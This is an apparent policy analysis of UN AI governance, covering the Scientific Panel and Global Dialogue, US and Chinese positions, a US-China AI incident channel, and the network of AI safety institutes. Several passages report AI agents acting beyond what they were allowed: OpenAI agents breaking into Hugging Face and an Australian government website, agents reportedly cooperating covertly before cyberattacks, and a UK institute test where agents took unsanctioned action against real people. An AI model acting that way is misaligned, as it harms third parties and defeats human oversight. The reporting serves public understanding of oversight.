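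Guterres added verification to the idea in Geneva. At a summit in India some months earlier, he had said that the Panel and the Dialogue could help countries "align our technical baselines", as reported in Open's *Guterres Urges Science-Led Global Cooperation, Calls for Facts Over Hype*. He gave the example of a start-up in New Delhi that could sell worldwide with confidence if countries shared benchmarks, according to The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026).

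This would add the sixth function, verifying conduct, if "verify risks" means checking that a company did what it had promised. The phrase could also mean confirming that a model has a dangerous ability, which is a matter of testing. Guterres did not say which body would do either, who would set the baselines, or what would happen to a developer that fell short of them.

Hausenloy and Dennis had already raised the main objection to a UN verifier in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a paper for the United Nations University. They argued that the UN has little technical capacity to oversee foundation models and should build norms and consensus instead. This objection does not defeat Guterres's proposal if the UN only agrees on the methods and others run the tests. There is some demand for outside testing. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a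 widening US-China divide* (2026), Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff report broad agreement among participants in their discussion that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government institutes. Those evaluators would still need access to the models, which a shared method does not provide.

Two of Guterres's less noticed proposals may be closer to a working review. In the same speech, he asked companies to sign an AI Child Safety Pledge. Signatories would not make a system accessible to children without child-specific testing and independent oversight, would prevent their AI from generating sexual images of children, and would connect children in crisis to human help. Two weeks earlier, he had asked major AI companies to measure and publish their systems' carbon, water and land footprint. Companies can accept both proposals without waiting for the Assembly. A company that did so would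 have made specific public promises, and any delegate at the next Dialogue could ask whether it had kept them. But a company that expects awkward questions can decline to sign.

### A UN-centred safety platform

The most ambitious design is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), which came from a programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a group of mostly Chinese institutions and companies, with some European and other contributors. The paper proposes a global platform for AI safety under a General Assembly mandate, built around the UN's digital technology office. The platform would coordinate, set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". Member states would take on duties gradually, at a later stage, through international conventions.

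This plan covers all six functions, at least in outline. The Panel would help identify and classify new risks and give early warning. Experts would discuss routine risks, specialised organisations would join them on risks to particular sectors, and the gravest risks would go to senior government leaders. This is a consultative function, provided the government concerned is expected to answer. For review, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh point to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which states review one another's performance. They also recommend monitoring frontier models and reporting across borders, with the IAEA's verification as a precedent. Their emergency measures go beyond review and include halting the deployment of a model or freezing financial flows.

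The description of the platform does not explain how states would vote, who could demand access to a model, or who would order a halt. It also says "gradually" without explaining how to get states to join, which is the hardest part because a convention binds only its members. The United States has already objected to a panel that only writes reports, and it is unlikely to change its mind for a platform that Chinese institutions helped to design.

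The tiered discussions could begin without a convention, since governments would only have to agree on whom to contact and when. But someone would have to decide when a risk is serious enough to involve ministers. If the Panel's classification triggered that step automatically, 40 scientists could in effect summon ministers, and India and Russia, which want the Panel kept strictly to its mandate, would probably resist. If governments kept the decision, the country where the risk arose could try to keep the discussion among experts.

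## The case that the UN bodies will remain talking shops

Sceptics expect governments to keep the Panel and the Dialogue about as weak as they made them in August 2025. Three weeks after the vote that created them, Chatham House called the new arrangements "a symbolic triumph" that would probably be "mostly powerless". Sceptics give four reasons: the mandate is vague, funding is not guaranteed, UN agencies compete for the work, and states have many other forums.

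One way to test these reasons is to ask which obstacles would remain if most governments came to want a review function. Those obstacles are much better reasons to think the two bodies will never review anyone than the ones that would disappear, which can only slow the bodies' growth.

### A mandate that governments left vague

The resolution is vague because governments could not agree on the details. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the former negotiator Tony Oweke writes that the Panel's Co-Chairs and Vice-Chairs therefore have to settle the rules on conflicts of interest and on how to prepare and approve reports, while the Panel also produces a report every year. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a plenary of all member governments sets such rules. Oweke calls the AI Panel's task "a tall order" for 40 experts who meet mainly online and mostly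 do not know UN procedure. They did finish the first report in about three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

Mishra and Manger (2025), by contrast, praise the resolution in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* for being more detailed than most multilateral agreements, with explicit mandates, timelines and outputs. Manger works on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, but both wrote in a personal capacity. The resolution is precise about what the bodies must produce and when, but vague about how they should work and what they might become, which it barely covers.

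Continuing disagreement behind the text is a bigger obstacle to a review function than the text's vagueness, which probably does not prevent one. If anything, loose wording gives the Panel room to stretch its role, as it has done with early warning. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (United Nations Foundation, 2026) reports "strong cautions" against mandate drift and against duplicating other forums at a meeting of ambassadors and UN officials in New York in February 2026. Participants also tied the Dialogue's credibility to concrete outcomes, even small ones. The Co-Chairs will find it hard to deliver these without some mandate drift.

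The sceptics' best evidence comes from the consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tabassi and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A review of frontier AI is evidently not the main thing governments want from the UN, though this doesn't prove that they oppose one.

Priorities can change, though, and the Assembly can rewrite its own resolution. Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, expects the review of the Global Digital Compact to leave many options open. Governments could add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue, begin talks on a legal instrument, or decide that both bodies are ineffective and shut them down. The vague mandate makes any expansion of the bodies' roles slow and uncertain, but it would not stop governments that wanted it.

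### No assured money

The two bodies depend on voluntary gifts and on UN support, which the General Assembly says must come "within existing resources and mandates". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has so far had very few donors. On the last page of the Panel's preliminary report, its secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, and says the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. The secretariat does not give the amounts, and some of the support was in kind.

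The "existing resources" were small to begin with. Much of the support comes from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In late 2024 the Secretary-General asked for $2.69 million to run that office in 2025, with 16 posts on the UN's regular budget. Ten of these would be new, and voluntary contributions already paid for the other six.

The office's predecessor had eleven positions, two of them vacant, and had received $5.27 million in voluntary contributions in almost four years, according to the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). More than 60 per cent of that money came from the European Union and one American foundation. The committee, which advises the Assembly on spending, supported the six transfers and opposed all ten new posts.

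Britain said it was disappointed with the committee's recommended cuts, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future*. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* reports that the Assembly's budget committee nevertheless followed the advice. Egriselda López of El Salvador, the ambassador who chaired the budget committee, later co-chaired the first Dialogue.

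The UN's finances then got worse. Its original budget proposal for 2026 included additional resources for the technology office, according to the United Nations. In September 2025 the Secretary-General revised the whole proposal, cutting resources by 15.1 per cent and posts by 18.8 per cent compared with 2025, according to IISD's *UN Revises 2026 Programme Budget Estimates, Responds to UN80 Initiative*. The United Nations put the revised total at 11,594 posts. The Assembly adopted a budget on 30 December amid worries about cash flow and members that pay late or only in part, as IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* describes. Any request for more AI staff now competes for money with departments that are losing people.

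The IPCC is a useful comparison because, like the AI Panel, it depends on voluntary contributions. It also gets a good deal of help in kind, with the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme providing the two senior posts in its secretariat and twelve governments supporting its technical units (IPCC, 2025). The AI Panel has no support this settled, yet even the IPCC is short of cash. In a fundraising paper, its secretariat reported spending 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025 and receiving 3.8 million (IPCC, 2026). The secretariat has frozen a vacant junior post, and it calculated that the cash would run out by the end of 2028 if contributions stayed at that level and planned spending went ahead.

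PINA, a Pacific news service, reported that only 19 per cent of the IPCC's approved 2026 budget had arrived by June. That spring, Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said that the panel should have enough money to finish its current reports and that the situation caused no "existential angst" (quoted in Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*). So a scientific panel can last for decades without assured money, though donors can put it in difficulty within a year or two. The IPCC is less useful for judging whether such a panel could become a review body, since it assesses research and does not examine what governments do.

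The sums are also small by the standards of governments, and UN budget requests can be larger when there is political demand. UN officials estimated that a draft resolution on international tax cooperation would cost nearly $5.96 million for 2025, more than twice what the technology office had asked for. A consultative function could cost less than either, because governments could supply their own staff, as the two governments in the Standing Consultative Commission did. Verification would be far more expensive, because the UN would have to hire people who can test frontier AI or pay someone else to do it. The shortage of money is therefore a serious obstacle to verification but a rather weak one to a procedure for raising concerns.

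### Agencies that want the same work

In the same article on the Panel, Oweke writes that shrinking donations push UN agencies to compete, and that the agencies sometimes give governments advice based on "self-serving interpretations of rules and procedure".

UN bodies have a lot of overlapping digital work to compete over. The UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions names twelve bodies active in digital cooperation, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to the World Health Organization. A 2021 survey of more than 40 UN entities drew over 500 submissions about their digital activities. The UN also has several groups to coordinate this work, including one for AI, and the Internet Governance Forum for policy discussions. The committee opposed the ten posts partly because it wanted these arrangements mapped before the technology office expanded, so the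 overlap has already left the AI bodies' main support office with fewer staff.

The overlap was easy to see in Geneva in July 2026. A UN forum on the information society began on the same day as the Dialogue and ran all week, and the ITU's own AI summit opened a day later. A few days earlier, the ITU had helped launch a commission on AI with about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. According to Tabassi and colleagues, the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, so it isn't a direct competitor. But it gives executives regular access to national leaders in a setting where they are unlikely to face questions about safety.

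The secretariat is a compromise between the system-wide support that governments wanted and control by the technology office. The preliminary report lists 21 people, without distinguishing full-time staff from those who lent some of their time. Nine come from the technology office, including its head, Amandeep Gill, and they handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. The remaining twelve come from six other UN bodies. Three are editors and drafters from the United Nations University, who answer to the Panel on content, and nine are rapporteurs from agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO.

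The argument from rivalry between agencies is the weakest of the four. Agencies that compete for mandates have good reason to want new ones, so rivalry could even help the case for a review function. The danger is that the function would be split among two or three agencies, but governments could prevent that by naming one body in a resolution.

### A crowded field of summits and clubs

In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, leaders of the G7 countries had lunch with AI executives in France, the United States hosted a summit on technology supply chains, the Dialogue met, and China held a world AI conference in Shanghai. Philippe Metzger heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets technical standards. "It's much more difficult to reach consensus" in such a fragmented world, Metzger says in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

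Sceptics argue that a government facing an awkward question in one forum can put its effort into another. None of the alternatives seems to require much of governments. The declaration behind the American supply-chain initiative is non-binding. The G7 leaders did not mention their own reporting framework on AI, although ministers had updated it in May. Oweke concludes that the separate series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 mobilised attention and money but struggled to turn commitments into lasting results.

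There is less evidence that states abandon one forum for another. Costa Rica, which helped lead the negotiations on Resolution 79/325, joined the American initiative in June 2026. So did El Salvador, whose ambassador was about to co-chair the Dialogue, and Germany, one of the Panel's donors. All three evidently thought they could support both the initiative and the UN bodies. Governments can also choose the more demanding forum. Many developing countries took international taxation to the UN because they thought the rules made by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, were unfair to them.

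The argument that countries with leading AI companies will not take part comes closest to ruling out a UN review of frontier AI. A majority in the General Assembly can rewrite a mandate, find a few million dollars and settle a dispute between agencies, but it cannot make those countries take part. The United States already objects to the Panel and the Dialogue in their current form. A review without those countries could still cover what other governments do, including whether rich donors deliver the help they promised, but it would have much less to examine on frontier AI unless the absent countries later chose to join.

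Some observers would be satisfied with a smaller role for the UN. One speaker in the discussion that Tabassi and colleagues summarise thought it could coordinate existing forums. This would add no review function, and most of the participating governments could probably accept it.

### Can a talking shop do harm?

A harsher charge is that the Dialogue lets governments look busy. A minister can make a speech about safety in Geneva, report at home that the country is helping to govern AI, and face less pressure to pass a law. Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, come close to making this charge in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, where they write that the Dialogue "remains exactly that: a dialogue". In their view, researchers and affected communities documented many of the harms years ago, and the problem is not a lack of opportunities to discuss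 them. They also complain that the Dialogue and the Panel's report seldom identified which companies or governments were responsible. The Panel's September brief, published five weeks later, partly addresses that complaint by naming OpenAI.

The European Union's conduct that summer does not prove the charge that the Dialogue did harm, though it appears to fit. The EU's representative in Geneva warned against a race to the bottom, yet in the same season the EU delayed its own obligations for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. A critic would need evidence that the EU, or any other government, would have been stricter without the Dialogue. Aneja and Gupta give no example of this, and a two-day meeting seems unlikely to have changed European law.

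A more certain cost is the time and money that small delegations must spend. Chatham House points out that travel, visa and financial barriers can make it harder for participants from poorer countries to attend meetings in Geneva and New York. The resolution leaves help with travel to donors.

The usual reply is that talk has value for countries that have had little say elsewhere. Mishra and Manger count more than 100 countries that the G7, the OECD and similar groups have largely left out. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Guterres promised every country "a seat at the table of AI" at the Dialogue's launch in 2025. Aneja and Gupta themselves credit the organisers with reaching new participants, since more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Oweke argues that the UN gives many of these governments a way to avoid depending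 later on technology and rules they had no part in making.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) considers a proposal from Geneva for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing AI governance initiatives. This could not offset American and Chinese dominance in AI, but it could help other countries develop shared safety baselines and strengthen their collective position. A country that buys all its AI from abroad has more influence when fifty others ask for the same safety information.

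The reply justifies holding the Dialogue but does not show that it will become more than a forum for discussion. Aneja and Gupta would keep open discussion for unsettled questions. For harms that researchers have already documented, they want the Dialogue to set clear expectations of companies and governments, including mandatory disclosure. The Co-Chairs choose the main topics, so they could divide the agenda this way in 2027, but governments would have to make disclosure mandatory.

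## What the United States and China want from the UN on AI

Most companies that build frontier AI are American or Chinese, so a UN procedure for asking about their conduct would depend on those two governments far more than on the other 191. The United States rejects any UN authority over AI but still sends delegates to the meetings. China supports a central role for the UN and has also founded its own international AI organisation in Shanghai. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to talk outside the UN about AI incidents.

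### The American case

During the February 2026 vote on the Panel's members, Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission to the UN, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate," according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Lovelace said the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and would work with "like-minded nations" instead.

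The argument rests partly on accountability. AI rules involve trade-offs, such as between safety and economic growth, or between free speech and the control of harmful content. Voters can remove a government that handles these badly, but not the General Assembly. Some of its members hold no free elections, and some use AI to watch their own citizens. Every member has one vote, so a standard may need these governments' support to win a majority. A government could, for example, cite a loosely worded UN text on harmful information to justify censorship.

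Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue makes rules, as their defenders can point out. But optimists hope that yearly reports and repeated questions will create demand for stronger powers, and American officials fear that they will. If Washington opposes giving the bodies stronger powers, it makes sense to object now, while they are weak.

The United States has a strong case against a UN regulator but a much weaker one against a consultative function. If Washington answered another country's questions about an accident at an American laboratory, American law would still govern the laboratory. Rivals could use such questions to embarrass US companies or to seek technical secrets. The United States accepted a similar risk in 1972, when it joined the Standing Consultative Commission even though Melvin Laird worried that this might expose what American intelligence could see.

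### From consensus to a warning about "drift"

The United States let Resolution 79/325 pass without a vote on 26 August 2025. Four weeks later Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international organisations to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. Letting the resolution pass evidently did not mean supporting it, so some reports are misleading when they call it unanimous.

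Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the Panel's members in February 2026. The UN and the Associated Press both give the count as 117 to 2. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. However, 117 is only about three-fifths of the UN's members, and 72 states cast no recorded vote. Those states may have quietly sympathised with the United States, or their delegates may simply have been absent.

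Lovelace also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the experts. Guterres said that three UN bodies had independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The complaint still has some basis, because the Assembly received one list of 40 names for 40 seats. Two Americans, the data-mining researcher Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, are on the Panel. Their government's vote did not keep them out because they serve in a personal capacity.

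In July, five months after voting against the Panel's members, the United States sent a speaker, Katy Strickland, to the Dialogue in Geneva. Richardson (2026) reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, written for the G20 Interfaith Forum, that Strickland urged governments to use AI widely and to treat industry as a full partner in shaping standards, because companies often understand the technology better than governments do. The United States will apparently use the Dialogue to exchange views, which is all that the Dialogue now offers.

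President Trump was blunter on 22 September, telling the General Assembly that Washington would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. The same day, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Kratsios returned to the Security Council the next day and warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His wording leaves room for dialogue that does not lead to UN authority.

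### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its Council presidency that month to call a ministerial briefing, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. According to Joris de Mooij's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

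Britain had already held the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States had called the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on AI and international security that France, Slovenia, Denmark and Greece backed on 31 December 2025.

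France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said that the international community "must now regulate AI".

France's approach works well for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. It is harder to apply to a company that loses control of its software without endangering peace between states. It has legal advantages over the General Assembly's approach, because the Security Council can bind states and the non-military limit in Resolution 79/325 does not apply to it. But the United States and China can each veto a binding Council decision.

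Four outsiders briefed the members. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's Co-Chair, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted fast and accurate incident reporting, along with secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to evaluate and verify what frontier models can do.

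These proposals cover reporting and verification better than consultation. Altman's secure channels come closest to a procedure for raising concerns, but answering a complaint is harder than sharing a warning. Altman also gave the American position some support when he said that AI's most important decisions needed "governments accountable to the people they serve", as Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reported. But he concluded that international cooperation was necessary.

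The fourth speaker, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, said the company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Cases like this make it harder to maintain a policy of working only with like-minded nations.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. Kratsios argued against this kind of plan, saying that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure. He also said that America wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report both statements in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

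China, by contrast, called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) similarly describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That description is fair, because China has supported the principle much more clearly than any particular method of oversight.

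### China's support for the UN, and its own organisation

The strongest case for China's position is that AI systems and their failures cross borders, so a country that built none of them can still be harmed. Rules written by a few rich countries would leave most of the affected people without a say, and only the UN includes every state. China voted for the Panel and, at the Assembly's June briefing, said it hoped the Panel would make practical recommendations. On 23 October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" together, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

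China's support for the UN is better evidence that it would help write rules than that it would submit to a review. After the September summit with Trump, Wang said that respect between the two countries included respect for sovereignty and for each side's choice of social system and development path (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Questions from a UN body about how Chinese ministries use AI on Chinese citizens would conflict with that principle. Questions about an accident that harmed people abroad would be easier to reconcile with it.

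The organisation in Shanghai is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN Dialogue opened in Geneva. The founders include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation, so it does not belong to the UN system or answer to the General Assembly. The agreement does commit it to the purposes of the UN Charter.

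WAICO's broad stated functions are to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South (mostly developing countries). In its reports on these aims, Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions no duty for members to report on themselves, answer one another's questions or admit inspectors. So far WAICO resembles the UN Dialogue more than the International Atomic Energy Agency.

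*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes WAICO's founding agreement as a treaty, which neither UN body has. A treaty could impose a duty to answer on the states that accept it. If China wanted to show that it takes review seriously, it could propose a consultation procedure among WAICO's members without waiting for the UN General Assembly. Other governments would be hard to persuade that a procedure based in Shanghai was neutral, particularly about Chinese companies, but it would at least test whether China itself would answer.

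WAICO could also compete with the UN for attention. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading international institution shaping the future of AI, which is roughly what supporters of the UN bodies want for them. Secretary-General Guterres did not treat it as a rival. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO has 29 members, compared with the General Assembly's 193, so for now it cannot match the UN's main advantage, its broad membership. Small states can also take part in both.

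### What Washington and Beijing agreed on incidents

Trump and Xi held summits in May and September 2026. AI reached the formal agenda shortly before the second one, through economic officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September and discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. They also discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations.

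The leaders' agreement, announced at the end of Xi's state visit on 25 September, was narrower than that discussion. Each government published a three-sentence version. The American version appeared in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it in full. The Chinese version is the seventh item in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

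| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

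"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American version does not limit the talks to more powerful future systems. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese version keeps "AI".

Neither version defines an incident, sets a deadline for notice or requires a reply. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In Wang's account, the leaders also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, but this adds no procedure.

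Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". This can lead people to confuse it with a separate agreement at the summit, in which the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on communication in military crises generally "as soon as possible". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

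The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that by October the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome of their leaders' next meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi were friendly in public when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

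Five days later the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next AI talks as scheduled for November. In the accompanying opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The September agreement contains no undertakings to measure conduct against, and such requirements would provide them.

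### A substitute for the UN, or a model for it?

The agreement's published terms provide for an exchange of views and perhaps for receiving reports. It would be consultative only if each side expected the other to answer. The Standing Consultative Commission had regular sessions, named commissioners and a treaty whose terms both sides could cite. As far as is publicly known, the US-China channel has none of these. That may change, since the United States and the Soviet Union also signed their treaty first in 1972 and settled the commission's arrangements later that year.

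Even a much stronger channel between the two governments would replace only part of what a UN procedure could do. The channel could deal with the most serious case, an AI failure that one power mistakes for an attack by the other. Both governments have reason to handle that quickly and privately, rather than at a yearly meeting in front of 191 other states.

China was not a party to either of the incidents that worried governments in September, so neither would obviously have gone through a channel between Washington and Beijing. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website in June, which Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed on the day of the Council meeting. Australia is a close American ally and can simply telephone for an answer. Laos or Paraguay would find it harder to get one, and a UN procedure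 would add the most for countries like these.

If American and Chinese officials use the channel to agree on what counts as an incident, how soon to report it and which office should receive the report, other governments could still copy those terms. Bengio asked the Council for a common definition, and the two countries with the most at stake are well placed to write a first version. De Mooij likewise thinks the UN's universal processes might eventually bring together the US-China deal and the work of smaller coalitions.

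The incentives of a two-country channel would be harder to copy. The United States and China both have leading AI companies, and each has a reason to answer the other's questions because it may soon need an answer itself. In a universal procedure, nearly every government would have questions but very few would have to answer them, so the United States and China would need some other reason to take part.

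### What each government would gain from a UN procedure

Supporting a UN review procedure would be an easier decision for China than for the United States. It would fit China's stated support for the UN, and developing countries, whose backing China seeks, would gain a way to question the companies that supply their AI. Many of the first questions would concern American companies. China's developers already work under domestic rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content, which officials could describe when China was reviewed. But China would have to accept that foreign governments may ask about events inside the country, and Beijing would probably want a right to refuse to answer on grounds of sovereignty.

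The United States would also benefit, though less. Chinese models have won users around the world, partly because they can cost less than American ones, and other countries will notice failures that the US government never sees. A UN procedure would let those countries raise the failures with China themselves, and China would find it harder to dismiss their questions as American rivalry. The procedure could also let American companies report an incident in one format instead of answering dozens of separate requests. But American companies would probably face the most questions at first, and any procedure could look like the drift that Kratsios warned about.

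To meet the American objection, a review procedure would have to be narrow. It could cover only incidents with effects in another country, leave all rule-making to national governments and let states decline to answer. The General Assembly could create such a procedure by resolution even if the United States voted against it. The United States could then ignore questions about OpenAI, but its failure to answer would be on record while its diplomats were seeking answers from China through a separate channel.

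## The case for building on the network of AI safety institutes

A government that asks another about an AI accident needs some way to judge the answer, and few foreign ministries can tell whether a company's account of its own model is accurate. One view is therefore that review will grow from the institutes that test models rather than from a UN meeting. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, calls the Network one of the most promising attempts to coordinate governments' work on AI risks.

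The institutes have staff who have tested advanced models, while Hausenloy and Dennis doubted that the UN had the technical capacity to oversee such models. With ten members to the UN's 193, the Network can also agree on methods faster. In theory, test results are harder to dispute than speeches, although the Network's own tests show that two results obtained in good faith can differ widely.

### What an institute does and how it gets access

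An AI safety institute is a government office that tests AI models and studies their risks. The Network's founding *Mission Statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations that help governments understand those risks and that suggest ways to reduce them. A typical test gives a model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer system, and counts how often the model succeeds.

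Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its tests with some safety filters off and the open internet available, because it wants to know what a model can do at its most capable. Such tests can cause the kind of accident that other governments would want to ask about. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. In 10 of 122 runs of a single hacking challenge, an AI agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later.

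Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. An institute usually needs a company's agreement to test a model that the company keeps on its own servers or has not yet released. The US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release.

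In June 2026 a US executive order added a second route, under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. As Tabassi and colleagues point out, it does not mention testing, and it is unclear whether the scheme will connect with CAISI's work. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the framework to the breaches by AI agents that summer. The White House is not publishing it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Other governments therefore cannot check their own methods against it.

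The European Union is the main exception to voluntary access. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, whose AI Office takes part in the Network, demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. That power covers models on the EU market, and the other nine members do not have it.

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

Britain and the United States announced institutes around the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The Network's members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, though some accounts date it from the Seoul statement. They also announced a joint statement on assessing risks and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to a fact sheet from the US National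 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States gave CAISI its present name that June. The Network changed its name in December. The UK government said the new name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Members may also have wanted a name that matched the US government's new terminology, since the United States was the Network's first host and has several of the leading AI companies.

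The network has had the same ten members since its launch, and Britain coordinates their work. They have met in San Francisco, Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul, usually alongside a summit or a research conference. In February 2026 they published a list of points of agreement and open questions. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the list as preparation for that month's summit in India. The guidance document followed in July. Individual institutes have also written about the open questions. Canada's argues that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help somebody build a weapon. The AI Security Institute says the members plan further guidance, especially on AI agents.

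### Three joint tests

The members have published three joint tests. All three were mainly about how to test, and the scores of particular models came second.

| Test | Institutes that ran models | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general questions in 14 languages |
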